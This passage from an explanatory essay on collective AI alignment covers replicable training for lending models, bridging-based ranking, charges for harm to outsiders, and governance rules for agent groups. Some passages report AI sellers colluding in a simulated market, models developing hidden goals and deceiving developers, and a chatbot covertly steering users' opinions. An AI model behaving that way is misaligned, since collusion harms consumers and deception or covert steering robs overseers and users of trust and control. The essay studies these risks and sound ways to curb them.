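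With one dataset, the developer can still run the training *k* times, changing only the random seed that determines the algorithm's random choices. Whether this helps depends on where the errors come from. A table for one applicant can show this, with a row for every seed and a column for every dataset the developer might have collected. Each cell records whether the model trained with that seed and dataset judges her correctly. If the errors fill a few whole columns, every seed misjudges her on those datasets, and retraining on them with new seeds is useless. If the errors fill a few whole rows, most seeds judge her correctly on any dataset, so new seeds help.

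The main theorem covers algorithms whose errors follow rows. An algorithm is ρ-pointwise replicable if, for every person, the same seed gives the same prediction on two independent datasets with probability at least 1 − ρ. Cohen and colleagues prove that if *q* is below 1/2, then for at least a share 1 − √ρ of datasets,

P(all *k* models are wrong) ≤ (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

A row of the table that is usually wrong has errors in at least half of its cells, so at most a fraction 2*q* of the rows can be usually wrong. Replicability makes each row nearly uniform, so in most columns at most a fraction √ρ of the rows differ from their usual answer. A new seed is therefore wrong with probability at most 2*q* + √ρ, and the probability that *k* independent seeds are all wrong is at most (2*q* + √ρ)ᵏ.

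Suppose *q* is 10%, ρ is 0.0001 and there are five lenders. If the lenders use copies of one model, all five fail the applicant 10% of the time, compared with 0.001% if they use models trained on separate datasets. If their models are trained on one shared dataset with different random seeds, the rate is at most 0.04% for at least 99% of datasets, and the theorem gives no bound for the rest.

The amount of data needed for this replicability guarantee grows at least roughly in proportion to 1/ρ², so reducing ρ from 0.01 to 0.0001 takes thousands of times as much data. Cohen and colleagues consider it more practical to collect *k* times the usual amount of data and split it among the models, unless the developer needs replicability for some other reason.

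They also prove that no training method can make up for missing information. Suppose one person in a thousand belongs to a group of creditworthy applicants with an unusual work history. A random dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them, and if it does, all the models trained on it may reject the whole group. Training more models on the same 1,000 people would not help, but a dataset of 5,000 people would reduce the chance of missing the group to 0.7%.

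The condition that *q* is below 1/2 is also a significant limit, because it excludes people whom the algorithm misjudges at least half the time. These people are the most likely to be turned down everywhere by mistake. If an algorithm's error rate is at most 5% in 99% of training runs, the proof allows up to 12% of people to fall into this group. The results also apply only to yes-or-no decisions. They do not cover separately trained models that share a pretrained component, which Cohen and colleagues leave for later work. Many products built on the same language model are in this category.

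Even where the method works, a lender has little reason to accept a model trained on a fifth of the data if a rival uses all of it. The two firms in Kleinberg and Raghavan's analysis faced a similar choice, and both picked the more accurate shared algorithm. But a vendor with many clients could assign them different models without waiting for them to agree. The method is also more promising for loans than for hiring, because a lender can approve one more applicant without turning another away, while letting one more applicant through a hiring screen doesn't create another job.

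### Ranking by agreement across opposed groups

Recommender systems can also have a target that depends on the whole population. Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that win approval from people who usually disagree, rather than posts that get the most engagement. The best-known example is Community Notes, in which volunteers on X write short corrections to misleading posts and rate one another's notes.

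To decide which notes to show, the software predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

rating = μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ.

Here μ is the overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generously the user rates notes, and *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is to people in general. The last term represents viewpoint and is large when the user's position on a scale of opinion, *f*ᵤ, matches the note's slant, *f*ₙ. The software estimates all these numbers from the ratings, without a survey of users' politics. It attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint, and X shows the notes that still have a high *i*ₙ.

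Suppose 80 raters are at −1 on the opinion scale and 20 are at +1, and all are equally generous. The last column gives μ + *i*ₙ, the rating with the effect of viewpoint removed.

| | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Helpful, all raters | Without viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note P | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Note Q | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Note P would win a simple vote because the larger group likes it. Bridging ranks note Q higher, and adding members to the larger group would not change that.

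Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a post gets almost half as many reposts after a note appears as it otherwise would. Over the post's whole life, the reduction is only a little over a tenth, because much of the sharing happens before the note appears. They measured the effect of a correction, not of ranking a whole feed by agreement.

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge came closer to testing that. Researchers submitted alternative ranking methods, and the organizers used a browser extension to apply five of them to the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of more than 9,000 people around the 2024 US election. On average, affective polarization fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, a very small effect. The methods differed, so the result isn't a clean test of bridging. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, which would weaken any effect on people who mostly use their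 phones.

The most serious problem with bridging is that it measures agreement rather than truth. If 90% of one group and 20% of the other rate an accurate note as helpful, it scores 55% and loses to note Q, even if Q corrects only a trivial error. The method may therefore suppress the corrections that matter when a false belief is part of a group's identity. A platform can reduce this problem by using bridging to choose which posts to promote and leaving questions of fact to fact-checkers.

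### Charging a model for harm to others

A more general approach is to subtract harm to outsiders from what the model tries to maximize. For each possible action *a*, the model would calculate

*U*(*a*) − λ*E*(*a*),

where *U* is the benefit to the user and *E* is the harm that the action adds for everyone else, given what all the other systems are doing. The weight λ is 0 for an assistant that considers only its user, and 1 for one that counts a stranger's loss as much as the user's gain. Economists call a charge of this kind a Pigouvian tax.

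Some evidence suggests that models can learn a limited version of this. Großmann describes work by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, who penalized AI agents for actions that would make future tasks harder to perform. This reduced side effects in controlled settings, but he considers it much harder to implement in open social environments. In the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI changed its rule that GPT should control side effects so that users can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, although Claude Opus told him that it makes no practical difference. In principle, users should not be the ones to waive protections meant for other people.

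Competition creates a further obstacle. Suppose a chatbot can write a long or a short letter to a public office. A long letter is worth 10 points to the sender and a short one 8. Everyone also loses points to delay: 6 if all letters are long, 3.5 if half are long, and 1 if all are short. The table shows each sender's gain after subtracting the delay.

| Letters that people send | Sender of a long letter | Sender of a short letter |
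|---|---|---|
| All long | 4 | – |
| Half long, half short | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| All short | – | 7 |

A long letter does 6 points of harm to others, and a short one does 1. With λ = 1, a chatbot would score the long letter at 10 − 6 = 4 and the short one at 8 − 1 = 7, so it would write the short one. Everyone is better off if all chatbots do this. But if only one of two equally popular chatbots does, its users get 4.5 points while its rival's users get 6.5. Each user can gain 2 points by switching, since one more long letter hardly changes the delay. If they all switch, everyone ends up with 4 points.

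Measuring *E* can be difficult even for a company that wants to pay the charge. Suppose the newspaper that loses 9%, 7% and 6% of its visitors to three AI services closes if it loses more than 10%. If any one of the services were removed, the newspaper would still lose at least 13% and close. The marginal effect of each service on the closure is therefore zero, although together they cause it. A regulator could instead divide the responsibility by averaging each service's effect over all the orders in which the three could have arrived. The second to arrive always pushes the newspaper past 10%, and each service is second in a third of the orders, so each is assigned a third of the harm. But this calculation requires data from all three companies.

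### Rules outside the models

A charge doesn't drive users to a rival if it applies to every chatbot. In the letters example, a charge of 3 points for long letters would reduce their value to 7, so senders would prefer short ones whichever chatbot they used. A page limit would also work. Both measures would work even if the chatbots were not trained to reduce the delay and had no information about it.

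*Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules of this kind for groups of AI agents. Its "governance graph" defines who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry penalties, and how the system records and reviews evidence. Monitoring and sanctions while the agents run are meant to make compliance each agent's best choice. Part of the paper's argument is that capable models may develop hidden goals and deceive their developers. But the case for outside rules doesn't depend on this, because honest chatbots would also cause the delay in the example.

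A companion study applied the idea to AI sellers that could collude in a simulated market. With the governance graph, severe collusion fell from half of the runs to about one in twenty. A written ban on collusion in the agents' prompts made no reliable difference. This gives some reason to doubt that written principles in general are enough, although a ban in a prompt is weaker than a text that developers use throughout training.

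Outside rules can create new problems. Bajaj and colleagues argue that changing the mechanism usually replaces one failure with another, because an AI judge is another agent with special authority, not a neutral auditor. In their credit experiment, separate votes removed the effect of speaking order, but the small model's judge then approved nearly everyone. When large models took turns instead, later agents almost never corrected the first agent's mistakes.

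This objection applies most to rules that require judgement. A limit on how often an agent may request a place in a queue needs only a counter, and the queue's owner can enforce it without knowing which model sent the request. Deciding whether two sellers have colluded is harder. The sellers in the companion study also had no way to leave the market, whereas agents on the open internet may be able to avoid a strict platform.

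### Targets without an agreed measure or a mandate

All of these proposals depend on some idea of what a better information ecosystem would look like, and people disagree about that. Großmann cites Peter Eckersley, who used impossibility theorems from social choice, the theory of collective decisions, to show that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable requirement. The proposals also conflict with each other. Bridging favors posts on which opposed groups agree, while training for variety rewards answers that differ, so a platform that pursued only one of these goals could do badly on the other.

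AI systems may also shift the target they pursue, a problem Großmann calls performative target shift. Suppose a company measures success by whether people feel that chatbots leave them free to think for themselves. People who get used to asking a chatbot first may report feeling just as free while relying on it much more. The score would stay the same even though what it was meant to measure had changed. Measuring behaviour, such as how often users check a second source, would be less vulnerable to this.

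Even a good measure would not give a company the right to steer society toward it. OpenAI's new Spec warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". The company's earlier *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue ...". By this standard, a chatbot would overstep if it decided the public was hearing too much of one opinion and quietly gave its users another, even if it was right about the imbalance.

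Public consultation could give companies some legitimacy. When OpenAI compared people's views on how models should behave with the rankings of a model told to apply its Model Spec, the two agreed about 80% of the time. But the model had also learned from data on human preferences, which may have raised the agreement. Even if people agree with a company's rules, that doesn't give the company the authority to set them. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic doesn't specify who has to approve changes to the constitution. Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling have proposed aligning AI with principles that come from a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than looking for one correct set of values, but objects that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

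A chatbot that gives millions of people the same four arguments influences public debate whether or not anyone intended it to, so ignoring this effect is no more neutral than trying to reduce it. A company can reduce it without choosing which opinion should win, for example by varying which sound arguments the chatbot presents and publishing the rule for selecting them.

### Does collective alignment only move the problem?

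Großmann's doubt about a separate standard for groups is a deeper objection. He argues that if aligning each model is supposed to justify deploying it, the guarantee must still hold when the model interacts with other aligned models. If a group needs its own standard, that guarantee does not hold, and the group's guarantee can fail in the same way when the group interacts with people and institutions. For example, a team of agents might cooperate perfectly and file only truthful claims for its clients, yet still overwhelm a court. If the court then used an AI system to sort the claims, claimants might learn to write for that system, and someone would have to examine those effects too.

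Good behavior at one level of a system does not guarantee good behavior at the next, but a target can be useful without such a guarantee. A lending regulator can limit how many creditworthy applicants are rejected by every model, and a chatbot company can limit how often its model repeats the same story idea. Neither needs a complete theory of a healthy society. Each target addresses a harm that people have already identified, and someone can check whether that harm has decreased.

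Partial targets risk shifting harm to something nobody measures. If a regulator counted only the applicants whom every lender rejects, lenders could lower the count by approving some people at random, including some who could not repay. The regulator would also have to track defaults.

Großmann's recommendations allow for such targets. He calls alignment an important form of risk control and wants developers to assess possible social effects during training, then monitor the actual effects after release. If AI agents begin to overwhelm a public submission system, he wants developers and the institution to work out a response together. But he rejects the idea that anyone could certify the whole system as aligned once and then stop monitoring it.
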